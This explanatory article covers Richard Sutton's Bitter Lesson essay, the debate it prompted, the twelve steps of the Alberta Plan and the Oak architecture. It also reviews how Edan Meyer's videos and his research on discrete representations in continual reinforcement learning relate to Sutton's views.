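# Edan Meyer on Richard Sutton's Bitter Lesson and Alberta Plan

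## Who is Edan Meyer, and what does Sutton's Bitter Lesson say?

Edan Meyer is a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta who also explains AI research on YouTube. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Richard Sutton, who invented several of its main methods, works at the same university and supervises Meyer's doctorate. Meyer received a master's degree in 2023, then worked as co-founder of a company called Intract before taking up a PhD place with Sutton, according to the list of former students that his earlier supervisor, Marlos Machado, keeps on the University of Alberta's *Note to Prospective Students* page. Meyer's connection to Sutton makes him well informed, but it is also a reason to check his account against Sutton's own texts.

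His research is on continual learning, in which agents keep learning throughout their lives, with no separate training phase. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent should encode what it observes. They wanted agents that "learn to achieve goals in their environments solely from their stream of experience". Meyer's YouTube videos often cover one paper each. *This AI Learns from YouTube* goes through a paper's methods and results and ends with a chapter of criticisms. *Sparks of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) covers GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is a neural network first trained to predict text and then usually trained further, often with RL. *Steps to AGI* walks through the Alberta Plan, the twelve-step research programme that Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski published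 in 2022. None of that video's nine chapter titles includes the name of *The Bitter Lesson*, the 2019 essay that made Sutton famous well beyond RL, and Meyer's choice of supervisor or subject doesn't show what he thinks of the essay.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a person has just moved to a new city and wants to find a quick way to cycle to work each morning. In RL terms, the cyclist is the *agent*, the view at each junction is an *observation*, and a turn left or right is an *action*. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, in this case minus one for every minute on the road. Nobody tells the cyclist which turn is correct, so they learn by trying different streets.

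The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole ride, even if the next minute goes badly. Meyer and colleagues write this total, the *return*, in the standard way:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, the return from any junction is minus the number of minutes left.

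A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. It lets the agent learn before the final result is in. Suppose the cyclist's estimate at some junction is −12, or twelve minutes to go. A minute after turning into a side street, the cyclist finds a bridge closed, and the estimate drops to −20. Adding the minute already spent gives −21, which is 9 worse than expected. That shortfall counts against the turn immediately, before the cyclist arrives. Sutton calls this temporal difference learning. In *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview, he gave the example of chess, where capturing a piece raises a player's estimate of winning, and the rise reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks the same mechanism could guide someone through ten years of building a company, with each sign of progress rewarding the steps that produced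 it.

The reward itself can be anything. Sutton's examples to Patel were winning, for a chess player, and getting nuts, for a squirrel.

An LLM starts with a different kind of feedback. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts the next word in a passage that people wrote, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the word the writer used. After training on enough written directions across the city, it could produce a route much like one a local would give. But its training score depends on matching the text, not on how long the ride takes. Patel objected that predicting the next word and correcting the error is already learning from surprise. Sutton replied that the next word is what the model should output, whereas an agent needs to predict what the world will do in response. The contrast is sharpest for pretraining, since developers often add RL afterwards.

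### The argument of the essay

Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* on 13 March 2019. In barely two pages, he argues that in AI "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This trend generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. If the cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. Sutton thinks most researchers have worked as though the computation available to them were constant. If it were constant, one of the few ways to improve a system would be to add what people already know about the problem.

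Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but later progress plateaus. Hand-built knowledge complicates a system and makes it less able to use general methods at scale, and people who have spent years on one approach have little time or inclination for the other. Eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computation. A fixed list of expert rules runs faster on a better machine, but it produces the same answers. Sutton believes that search (trying out many possible continuations and comparing where they lead) and learning are the two methods that can make use of more computation without limit.

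Sutton's first example is chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using massive, deep search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also used human chess knowledge, which complicates Sutton's account. The physicist Michael Nielsen, drawing on a paper by the Deep Blue team, notes that the machine evaluated about 200 million positions a second at its peak but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One of these gave a rook about half the credit for an open file when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. The team considered this feature critical in the second game of the match.

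Deep Blue was a hybrid, so the chess case for Sutton's lesson rests on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which came two decades later. AlphaZero started with the rules, had no hand-made features, and learned by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost heavily to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, the sequence still fits Sutton's pattern, but it shows how little Sutton claims by saying "ultimately". The word could mean five years or a hundred, so it doesn't help a researcher choose a method for the next five.

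Computer Go followed about twenty years behind chess. Early programmers used knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton says those efforts proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning mattered more in Go than it had for Deep Blue. Through self-play, later programs learned a value function, which judges how good a position is, something experts had tried to write down.

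Sutton's speech recognition example is a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a statistical process and work out the most likely hidden sequence behind the sounds. The statistical entrants won, and deep learning later used even less human knowledge and more computation. His last example is computer vision. Researchers once looked for edges, "generalized cylinders", or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Deep networks use none of these and have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image.

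The four cases differ in where their data comes from, which affects how widely the lesson applies. A game program can produce its own data by playing, which needs only computation, while speech and vision systems learned from recordings and pictures that people had gathered and often labelled. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, thinks games are a poor analogy for language because people have to keep supplying the facts and the linguistic patterns.

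Sutton also chose cases that support his lesson. Nielsen offers counterexamples. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in factoring whole numbers, better algorithms from human insight have achieved far more than faster chips. One can reply that these are not AI problems, but Nielsen suspects that this defines AI as whatever human understanding handles badly. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who credits rapid progress in protein folding and in parts of physics to combining machine learning with known symmetries. Rezende would apply the lesson mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That restriction seems sensible, and the lesson still applies widely, since most of what people know about seeing, speaking or running an office is knowledge they can't write down as equations.

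Sutton's second conclusion, which gets less attention, is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or other agents. They should build in only "meta-methods", procedures that find good approximations to that complexity themselves. He wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This connects the essay to his work on RL, because an agent that discovers things needs a way to test its beliefs, and a reward and a stream of observations provide one.

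### Two common misreadings

Sutton wrote in the essay that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. Some readers nevertheless take the essay as a ban on human knowledge. He was blunter in 2026 on a podcast episode, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that what an agent has already learned and what it learns next "should be friends". Still, the misreading has some basis. In the same essay he tells researchers to build in only the meta-methods, and when Patel asked why one couldn't begin with human knowledge and add experience afterwards, Sutton said that nothing in principle forbids it but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He probably accepts the use of prior knowledge but is wary of people who are fond of it.

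The other misreading is that scale is enough. Rogers separates a "soft" version of the lesson, that approaches relying on computation have historically beaten those relying on human knowledge, from a "hard" version, that scale is all anyone needs. Only the soft version is in the essay. More computation doesn't help a method that can't use it, and finding methods that can is hard research. Sutton told his Sequoia Capital hosts that "you need fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. When one host added "rather than scaling with data", Sutton replaced "data" with human input. The correction matters because LLM enthusiasts have used the essay to justify ever larger models, while Sutton counts LLMs as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

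He also presents the lesson with less certainty than many who cite it. He told Patel that it is an empirical observation about seventy years of history and that "it doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

### Brooks's objection

Six days after the essay came out, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI still relied on the human ingenuity Sutton wanted to leave behind, only in a different place. His main example was image labelling, then one of deep learning's most celebrated successes. The networks worked because people had designed their front end to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from scratch would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

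Brooks made a similar argument about colour. A network trained for autonomous driving had mistaken a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red, and they see a surface as red under very different lighting. Engineers could build that ability in, or they could collect a vast training set whose labels teach it. Brooks thought the second approach still put in the same human knowledge, and he called the claim that people were no longer involved "sleight of hand". People also chose the network's architecture and training regime, and they designed special chips, each tied to a particular kind of network, to run the finished network on less power.

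He also argued that training had become too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments, and that Moore's law was slowing. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, he wrote, compared with 20 for a human brain. His own lesson from the seventy years was to count everything a solution requires, including all the ingenuity.

A defender of Sutton can accept most of these facts. Peike Li wrote some years later that human knowledge "keeps moving upstream" while machines take over the layers below. On this view, Brooks was right about the shift but underrated its benefits. The designers of convolution made one assumption, that an object looks much the same wherever it appears, and other engineers could then reuse it for faces, tumours and road signs. Somebody who writes a stop-sign detector by hand has to start again for the next sign. Sutton's essay also named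 convolution as one of the few things modern vision systems keep, so it is hardly a counterexample. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful test, that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones, but admitted that it is far from obvious how to do this.

Brooks was right that only organisations with very large budgets would be able to pay for the computation, but he seems to have been wrong that progress would suffer as a result. In 2025 Patel pointed out to Sutton that LLMs, which require such budgets, had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nielsen accepted that Moore's law was fading and that the lesson would apply less strongly as it did, but he guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve a million-fold or more over the next few decades, through specialised chips and circuits stacked in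 three dimensions.

Brooks's point about training sets is harder to answer, and Sutton's own side now makes a similar one. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab, told Sequoia Capital that synthetic training data still depends on human experts because somebody has to decide which data are good. He said much the same about simulators for self-driving cars, which engineers must keep repairing when real roads differ from the simulated ones. Brooks concluded that engineers should be honest about this human work and put it wherever it takes the fewest resources. Javed and Sutton instead conclude that the agent should gather its own data, build its own simulator, and correct both when the world differs from what it expected.

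## How does Meyer explain the Alberta Plan?

Meyer divides *Steps to AGI* into nine chapters. After an introduction, he covers "Core problems", "Alberta Plan tenets" and "The Common Model". He then gives an overview of the twelve steps, goes through them in two halves, and finishes with a chapter on intelligence amplification and the singularity and another called "Thoughts". The public listing has these titles but no transcript or date, so it shows the order of his explanation but not his wording or conclusions. The details of these topics have to come from *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a fourteen-page document by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski.

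### Core problems

Sutton named one core problem, the Big World Problem, when he presented the plan in the summer of 2022, though the plan has no heading called "Core problems". *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022), an account of his talk by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, describes the problem. Any agent is far smaller than the world around it, so it can only approximate how that world works and which action is best. The world also keeps changing, so an approximation that works today may fail tomorrow.

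Sutton and Khurram Javed gave Sequoia Capital a fuller version in 2026. The world contains other agents, some as complex as the agent itself, and even the two largest minds in existence couldn't hold complete models of each other. An agent with limited capacity therefore does best to fit its approximations to the part of the world it is in, and it has to learn again when it moves to another part. Javed's example was people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of how the body is positioned, after relying on it for twenty years. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years their brains can adjust, and they can learn to walk again by looking at their feet.

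The world's size is a reason for an agent to keep learning only if the agent's surroundings or tasks also change in ways its designers didn't foresee. A thermostat is part of the same enormous world, but it works without learning because its surroundings hardly change. Unforeseen change is a safe assumption for a household robot or a personal assistant, but a weak one for a chess program.

Sutton drew two requirements from the problem, which he called "the seed of the Alberta Plan". They are continual learning and meta-learning, or learning how to learn better, so that past experience helps the agent solve new problems. He also described the plan as a retreat, in which researchers go back to the simplest setting where each problem arises and try to solve it there.

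### The tenets

Sutton and colleagues want all learning to come from ordinary experience, meaning the agent's observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of the environment. Their reason is the Bitter Lesson. They accept that human input can improve a system, but they don't make it a research priority. The wording is more absolute in an abstract that the Czech Technical University published for a talk by Sutton, where the plan "expends no effort trying to capture domain knowledge".

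The Alberta Plan also calls for the same processing at every moment, which it terms temporal uniformity. If the agent learns, it learns on every time step, and the same goes for planning. Sutton and colleagues adopt this partly as a constraint on themselves, to reduce the number of possible designs, and they accept that breaking it may sometimes be better. That caution seems right, since people arguably break it by sleeping and by picking up languages more easily as children.

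Computation keeps getting cheaper but never becomes infinite, so an agent that has to react quickly can't wait until it has found the best action. The plan therefore has the agent act on a learned habit right away while it thinks in the background. The habit can even be a way to delay, as when a chess player puts off a committing move until she is sure of it.

The remaining tenet is that the environment may include other agents, which can cooperate or compete and may change their behaviour in response to what the agent does. Sutton and his co-authors treat this as a special case, but it matters for their last step, in which the other agent may be a person the AI is helping.

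### One time step in the common model

Sutton's common model of the agent has four parts: perception, policies, value functions and a transition model. He thinks very different fields study the same kind of decision-maker. According to Amii, it might be an algorithm in AI, a person in psychology and a central bank in economics.

Suppose the cyclist who was looking for a quick way to work now rides all day as a paid courier. A time step begins when the cyclist receives a new observation, perhaps a view of a junction and an order on the phone, and a reward, which is the money earned since the last step.

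Perception combines the observation with the last action and what the courier already remembers to produce the *state*, a summary of past experience that all the other parts use. The state might include that a bridge now out of sight was closed this morning. The main policy uses the state to pick an action, such as turning left. Meanwhile, the value functions evaluate the new state, and the agent uses temporal difference learning to correct its previous estimate and its policy.

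The transition model learns from the same event. It predicts the next state and reward from the earlier state and the action. Because it works with states rather than raw observations, it doesn't have to predict every detail of the next view. Once the model is good enough, the agent can use it to plan. The agent imagines an action, evaluates the imagined result with its value functions, and adjusts its policy and values much as if the event had happened. A courier waiting at a red light, for example, can work out that a route is bad without riding it. Planning runs in the background when it doesn't interfere with perceiving, acting and evaluating, which must happen on every step.

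The Alberta Plan's version, which Sutton and colleagues call the base agent, differs from the common model mainly in allowing several policies, each with its own value function. The courier could have one policy for earning money and another for crossing the river.

This is closer to a list of jobs than a working design, as the Alberta Plan acknowledges. It describes learning value functions and policies as the best understood part. Perception is perhaps the least understood. Researchers have built perception by hand, for instance by having an Atari-playing agent remember the last four frames, but how an agent should learn it is still an open question. General-purpose planning with a learned, imperfect model is also unsolved.

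### Steps 1 to 6: learning without a model

The Alberta Plan, a plan for general intelligence, begins with a weighted sum rather than an agent. Sutton and colleagues wanted to face the hardest issues as early as possible, each in the simplest setting that contains it. They also recognised that nobody can build the whole system without good parts, or know which parts are needed until the whole exists. So they expected people to work on several steps at once and out of order.

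**Step 1** is continual supervised learning with given features. Say the courier wants to predict how many minutes a delivery will take from a fixed list of features, such as the distance, the rain and the colour of the parcel. The prediction y is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. After each delivery, the learner corrects every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) x̃ᵢ

Here y* is the actual delivery time, x̃ᵢ is the feature after rescaling by its recent mean and spread, and αᵢ is the *step size*, which controls how much the weight changes. Suppose the prediction was five minutes too short and distance and colour both have a rescaled value of 1. A step size of 0.1 raises the weight on distance by 0.5, while a step size of 0.001 raises the weight on colour by only 0.005.

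Engineers often use their knowledge of the problem to choose a single step size for all the weights. Step 1 must replace this choice with an algorithm that learns a separate step size for each weight, and so learns without being told that distance matters and colour doesn't. The algorithm has to keep adjusting the step sizes as the right weights change, for example after the city opens a new cycle lane. Sutton published a method for this in 1992, but thirty years later he and his co-authors wrote that even the effect of rescaling features online had "yet to be definitively established".

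The Alberta Plan can use supervised learning without labelled training sets because the correct answers come from experience. Nobody has to label the courier's deliveries, since the correct answer is known when each delivery ends.

**Step 2** lets the learner create new features, such as "rain on a steep street", by combining old ones. It can keep only a limited number, so it must generate promising candidates, test them, and discard weak features to make room. Sutton described one such method, his group's *continual backprop*, to Sequoia Capital. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, starts from random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide. Continual backprop keeps adding new units with fresh random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful.

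**Step 3** moves from separate examples to a continuous stream, where each moment depends on earlier ones. The agent now learns *general value functions*, which predict the future total of any signal, not only reward. The courier might predict how much rain will fall before the next stop. The current observation is rarely enough to make these predictions, so the agent must also learn what to remember, which involves perception. Ideally it also learns *off-policy*, meaning it learns what would happen under one way of behaving while it behaves in another.

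**Step 4** adds control. The agent has an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that evaluates them, and the two have to keep learning together without destabilizing each other. The critic comes from the first three steps. This step starts with bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks from a few options with unknown payoffs, and builds up to long sequences of actions using features the agent has found itself.

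**Step 5** changes the agent's goal to maximising its average reward per step. The courier's work never ends, so the plain sum of its rewards grows without limit. Discounting later rewards keeps the sum finite but favours the near future. Instead, the agent learns its average reward, subtracts it from each reward, and treats the value of a state as how much better or worse than average things will go from there.

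Suppose the courier receives a reward of 2 when the average is 1.5. The current state has an estimated value of 3, and the next state has a value of 4. The error in the estimate is

δ = reward − average reward + next value − current value = 2 − 1.5 + 4 − 3 = 1.5

The reward was 0.5 above average, and the courier moved to a state whose value is 1 higher. With a step size of 0.1, the value of the earlier state rises from 3 to 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 3.15. The step size is small because one good minute could be luck.

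**Step 6** is to find suitable problems to test all this on. Most tasks in OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of RL tests, are episodic, meaning they end and start again. Sutton and colleagues proposed converting them into tasks that never end, and also using existing never-ending tasks such as managing a queue or foraging in a simulated world. Researchers have kept building such tests. *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), for example, introduced a lightweight one for agents that must keep learning in a big world they can only partly observe.

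### Steps 7 to 12: planning and abstraction

The first six steps rework *model-free* methods, which learn what to do without predicting how the world will respond. The rest add a model that makes those predictions. They come later because an agent that plans with a changing model depends on all the earlier steps. It needs continual learning to keep the model correct, useful features to describe states, and sound values to judge imagined outcomes.

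**Step 7** develops planning for average reward, in small increments that can run while the agent acts. The methods are first developed with a table that has one entry per state, then have to be extended to worlds too large for a table. **Step 8** combines perception, feature finding, a model and planning into a first complete prototype. Its model looks only one time step ahead, so planning a flight to another city would mean planning each muscle movement, which would take far too long. Sutton and colleagues expected this prototype to be "weak and limited in many ways".

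**Step 9** improves how the agent chooses what to imagine. If the courier finds a bridge closed, rethinking routes on the other side of town is of little use. An older method called prioritised sweeping starts with the states whose values have just changed and works backwards through the states that lead to them. The order matters a great deal when the agent has time for only a few imagined moves per step.

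**Step 10** addresses the one-step limitation with the STOMP progression (subtask, option, model, planning). The agent picks a feature that has proved useful, such as being on the north bank of the river, and sets itself the *subtask* of making that feature's value high. The ordinary reward still counts along the way, so a very expensive taxi wouldn't be a good solution. Solving the subtask gives the agent an *option*, which is a policy and a rule for when to stop. The agent then learns a *model* of the option, perhaps that crossing takes eight minutes and usually ends near the market. In *planning*, it can now treat the whole crossing as one move.

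Javed gave Sequoia Capital a good example of why the agent should find these abstractions for itself. Elite athletes do very specific things that a designer wouldn't have thought of, and they have odd, private terms for them or sometimes no name at all.

**Step 11** is Oak, an architecture that also decides which abstractions to keep. If planning never uses an option's model, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries a new feature. Better features make better subtasks, and the results of planning show which features were worth having. Oak also has an "option keyboard" for combining options like notes in a chord, so that an agent could head for the north bank and save its battery at the same time. The plan leaves open whether a combination should blend existing skills or define a new subtask that the agent has to learn.

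### Intelligence amplification and the singularity

**Step 12** is to demonstrate that one agent can help another, human or artificial, make faster and better decisions. Sutton and colleagues describe two versions. An "exo-cerebellum" would mainly supply predictions and useful features, while an "exo-cortex" would also form policies and plan on its partner's behalf. They cite an early experiment by Pilarski and colleagues in which an agent that made predictions sent signals to another that made decisions. The Alberta Plan acknowledges that its last steps are less concrete than the others and will probably change as researchers get closer to them.

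Meyer's chapter title pairs this step with the singularity, usually understood as the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee what happens. The plan doesn't use the word, but Sutton described a similar idea in his 2022 talk. He compared the arrival of such an AI to the rise of life on Earth and said, as Amii reported, that life would then make more life "through design". The twelve steps don't go that far. An Oak agent would rebuild its own features, options and models, but within an architecture that people gave it. To redesign the architecture, an agent would have to be good enough to do AI research. The authors may well expect a general intelligence to manage that, but none of the steps tests for it.

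### Where the plan stands in 2026

The plan's authors worked at both the university and DeepMind's Alberta office until DeepMind closed the office. In May 2023, Sutton announced a non-profit called OpenMind Research to carry out the plan, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). That September he also partnered with John Carmack, the games and virtual-reality engineer, at Carmack's company Keen Technologies, as Taproot Edmonton reported in *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023). In July 2026 he and Javed left Keen to start Oak Lab, a Toronto company named after the plan's eleventh step. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* quotes Sutton as saying they wanted "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence".

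Oak has developed since 2022. In the abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every learned weight has its own step size, which applies the idea of Step 1 to a whole agent. The four-part STOMP progression now has a fifth part, feature construction, at the start. Oak is still more a vision than a finished system. galtay, a blogger who took notes on Sutton's talk about Oak at the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference, enjoyed it but thought Sutton sounded like someone explaining exciting ideas he hadn't "totally worked out yet".

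Oak Lab's long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since storing that many parameters in memory alone would probably take more than that. Sutton replied that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves a hundredfold in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need only 20. His arithmetic is right for ten years, but over five, the short end of the range they gave, the gain is only tenfold. If doubling takes two years instead, efficiency improves 32-fold in ten years, and the same system would still need about 63 watts. Reaching the target will probably take better algorithms as well as better chips, and Javed believes the right algorithms could already use less than 2,000 watts.

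The more immediate obstacle is Step 2. Sutton told the same hosts that continual deep learning is "almost the most important" step, because an agent that had it could keep its model of the world up to date. A network that trains on one new example at a time tends to damage what it has already learned, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton considers this "totally curable" by giving each weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move, and steadily introducing new units. He hopes to put the two together well within a couple of years. Javed doubts that anyone could simply apply the cure to an existing model. He thinks the network would have to train from scratch, learning how to learn while it learns everything else.

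Sutton also said that the field has no examples of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. That is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero did so for board games and Atari in 2019. Javed's correction, that nobody has done it with abstractions the agent discovered itself, was better. Steps 10 and 11 aim to do this.

In 2022, Sutton and his colleagues described the Alberta Plan as a plan for the next five to ten years, and Sutton put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four. Four years later, the second of the twelve steps is still unfinished. This is weaker evidence against the plan than it may seem, because they deliberately put hard problems first and never expected to finish the steps in order. But the plan sets no dates and few criteria for success at individual steps, so it is difficult to tell slow progress from a mistaken approach. Early benchmark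 scores won't settle the question either, since Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first. Forgetting would be a fairer test, because if Sutton is right, Oak Lab should fairly soon be able to show a large network that learns from a single stream of experience for months without losing its old skills.

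## Where do Meyer's other videos and his research agree with Sutton or depart from him?

Meyer agrees with Sutton most clearly in his research, which starts from the Big World Problem. His experiments follow Sutton's methods less closely, and his videos on LLMs and large-scale training explain other people's work without clearly judging Sutton's claims. His main research is a paper on discrete representations, written with Adam White and Marlos Machado, and a master's thesis on the same line of experiments.

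### Discrete and continuous representations

An agent that learns from images usually compresses each one into a shorter list of numbers and learns from that. In a *continuous* representation, each number can take any value, while in a *discrete* one, each stands for one of a fixed set of categories.

In *Characterizing Discrete Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer (2023) produced both kinds with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. An ordinary autoencoder might compress part of an image to (0.9, 0.7) and pass those two numbers to the agent. A vector-quantised autoencoder also learns a short list of reference points and matches its result to the nearest one. If the list is (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the second point is the closest, so the agent receives (0, 1, 0), a *one-hot* vector with a 1 in second place and zeros elsewhere. In the policy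 experiments, each image became 36 such vectors with 256 places each.

One-hot vectors may reduce interference, though they look wasteful. When a learner corrects the weight on one category, its predictions for the other categories don't change, whereas correcting the weight on a continuous number changes its predictions in every situation where that number isn't zero.

### World models with limited capacity

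Meyer tested this first on world models, which the Alberta Plan calls transition models. He used three small grid worlds from Minigrid: an empty room, one with walls to get around, and one where the agent had to pick up a key and open a door to reach the goal. The models learned from a fixed set of recorded steps, then predicted up to 30 steps ahead. Each prediction was based on the one before, so errors could build up.

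He scored the models by KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the real one and is zero when they match. Suppose the agent really has the key by a certain step in half of all runs, but the model puts the figure at 10%. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) ≈ 0.51

The discrete models did better as the worlds became more complex, mainly because they learned events that were rare in the data. Meyer then varied the size of the world model. Above a certain size, he found no clear difference between the two kinds. As the models shrank, the continuous ones got worse faster.

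The discrete autoencoder might have kept more useful information about the image. To check, Meyer gave one model the one-hot vectors, such as (0, 1, 0) in the example above, and another the reference points themselves, such as (1, 1). Both identify the same entry in the list, and in the experiment he made them the same length. The model that used the reference points did badly and almost never predicted picking up the key. This is the most informative of his experiments because it separates what a representation contains from how it is written down. It also suggests that "discrete" is a slightly misleading name for what helps, since the reference points come from a finite list too. Meyer and colleagues point instead to the one-hot vectors being sparse (mostly zeros) and binary.

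The advantage of one-hot vectors may not carry over to other kinds of task. The 2025 paper *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* compared encodings on tasks where actions are quantities, such as how hard to turn a joint. Discrete states again beat continuous ones, but codebook encodings worked better than one-hot vectors.

### Learning a policy, then relearning it

The next experiments trained agents to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At first, the continuous agents learned faster than the discrete ones in the world with walls, and there was no significant difference in the world with the key. Meyer found that the discrete autoencoder learned more slowly, which held the agent back. When he let both autoencoders train before the agents began learning to act, the discrete agents reached the same performance in a fraction of the time.

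He then moved the inner walls and objects to random new places every 40,000 steps in the world with walls and every 100,000 in the world with the key, while keeping the goal in place. Averaged over 30 runs, the discrete agent adapted faster and performed better in all ten layouts of both worlds. Its autoencoder also worked better on unfamiliar layouts, since its error in rebuilding the image rose much less after each change.

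Meyer added two more agents for comparison. One had no autoencoder and learned to act from pixels using reward alone. It did far worse than the others. The other used fuzzy tiling activations, which produce sparse but not fully discrete vectors. It beat the ordinary continuous agent in all ten layouts with walls and seven of the ten with a key, but the discrete agent beat it in nine of the ten with walls and all ten with a key. Meyer took this as a hint that sparsity accounts for much of the discrete agent's advantage.

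That reading is less certain because the vectors also differed in length. The continuous agent received 256 numbers, the fuzzy one 2,048 and the discrete one 9,216, and the agents with longer vectors performed better. A longer input gives the first layer of a network more weights to learn with. But Meyer tried much longer fuzzy vectors when tuning that method and settled on 2,048 numbers, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

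### Where the research follows Sutton

Meyer endorses Sutton's premises in his own words. His thesis describes the agent's world as "vastly larger than itself" and, from the agent's point of view, "forever changing". He also says the quest for an agent that learns without prior knowledge or human intervention motivates his work. In the acknowledgements he thanks Sutton for changing his view of research and teaching him "how to think big by first thinking small". His choice of grid worlds fits that advice and the Alberta Plan's retreat to simple settings.

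His case for learned representations is also close to the Bitter Lesson. Designers can adapt an agent's observations to a particular environment by hand, he writes, but such changes "do not scale", so the agent should learn its own representation. He also cites a study that points the other way, in which researchers wrote a general recipe for turning Atari screens into binary features, and a simple linear learner that used them played nearly as well as a deep network. Meyer objects that the recipe produces millions of features, many of which may be useless.

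Meyer doesn't choose between two designs for a whole agent, Sutton's common model and JEPA, which is by the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun. He notes that both have a perception module that processes observations before anything else uses them, and his argument about representation applies to either.

### Where it departs from him

Meyer's agents differ from the one Sutton wants, which has no separate training phase and learns on every time step. Meyer's learned in batches of 256 steps, and in the changing worlds their autoencoders had a head start of 200,000 or 500,000 steps, five times as long as each layout lasted. He introduced the head start to make the comparison fair, but he also argued that a long-lived agent would easily make up for the time spent learning an initial representation through "a lifetime of faster adaptation". This is the closest he comes to explicitly qualifying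 Sutton's position, and the qualification is mild because the autoencoder kept learning afterwards.

The other departure concerns what an agent should predict. When Meyer interviewed Sutton for his channel, Sutton complained that people outside RL were fixated on predicting the next observation or video frame. He thought they did this because the next frame is a ready-made label, which suits the tools of supervised learning. In his view, an agent should instead predict consequences several steps away that it can influence, such as whether a glass will spill if someone drops it.

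Meyer's world models predict one step at a time, and the states they predict come from a network trained to reconstruct pixels. The Alberta Plan's first prototype also uses a one-step model, so that part is not much of a departure from Sutton. Reconstructing pixels is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view, since it makes the network keep whatever information helps reconstruct the image, whether or not it matters to the agent. Yet the agent that learned from reward alone did worst in Meyer's tests, so a training signal of the kind Sutton distrusts was very useful, at least in small worlds.

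### Would a bigger network be enough?

Meyer's experiments use small networks in grid worlds, not LLMs, so they can't test what Sutton says about LLMs. In Patel's summary, Sutton argues that LLMs can't learn on the job and that no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new architecture. One of Meyer's results could even encourage someone who believes in scaling, since the gap between the two kinds of world model disappeared once the models were big enough, though Meyer argues that no model will ever be big enough for the real world.

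That answer is an assumption in the thesis, but he later co-wrote a paper that tries to make it precise. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as a computation running inside its environment, so its capacity is always limited relative to what surrounds it. The paper defines a quantity called *interactivity*, which measures how much an agent gains by continuing to learn:

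interactivity = prediction error if learning stops − prediction error if learning continues

An agent's interactivity is the amount by which learning reduces its error in predicting its future experience. If the error would be 10 with learning switched off and is 6 with it on, its interactivity is 4. To keep interactivity high, the agent has to seek out experience that it can't yet predict but can learn to. Pure noise doesn't help, because the error stays high with or without learning, and familiar experience doesn't help, because the error is already low. The agent can find new experience by changing its own behaviour, so the world doesn't need to change by itself.

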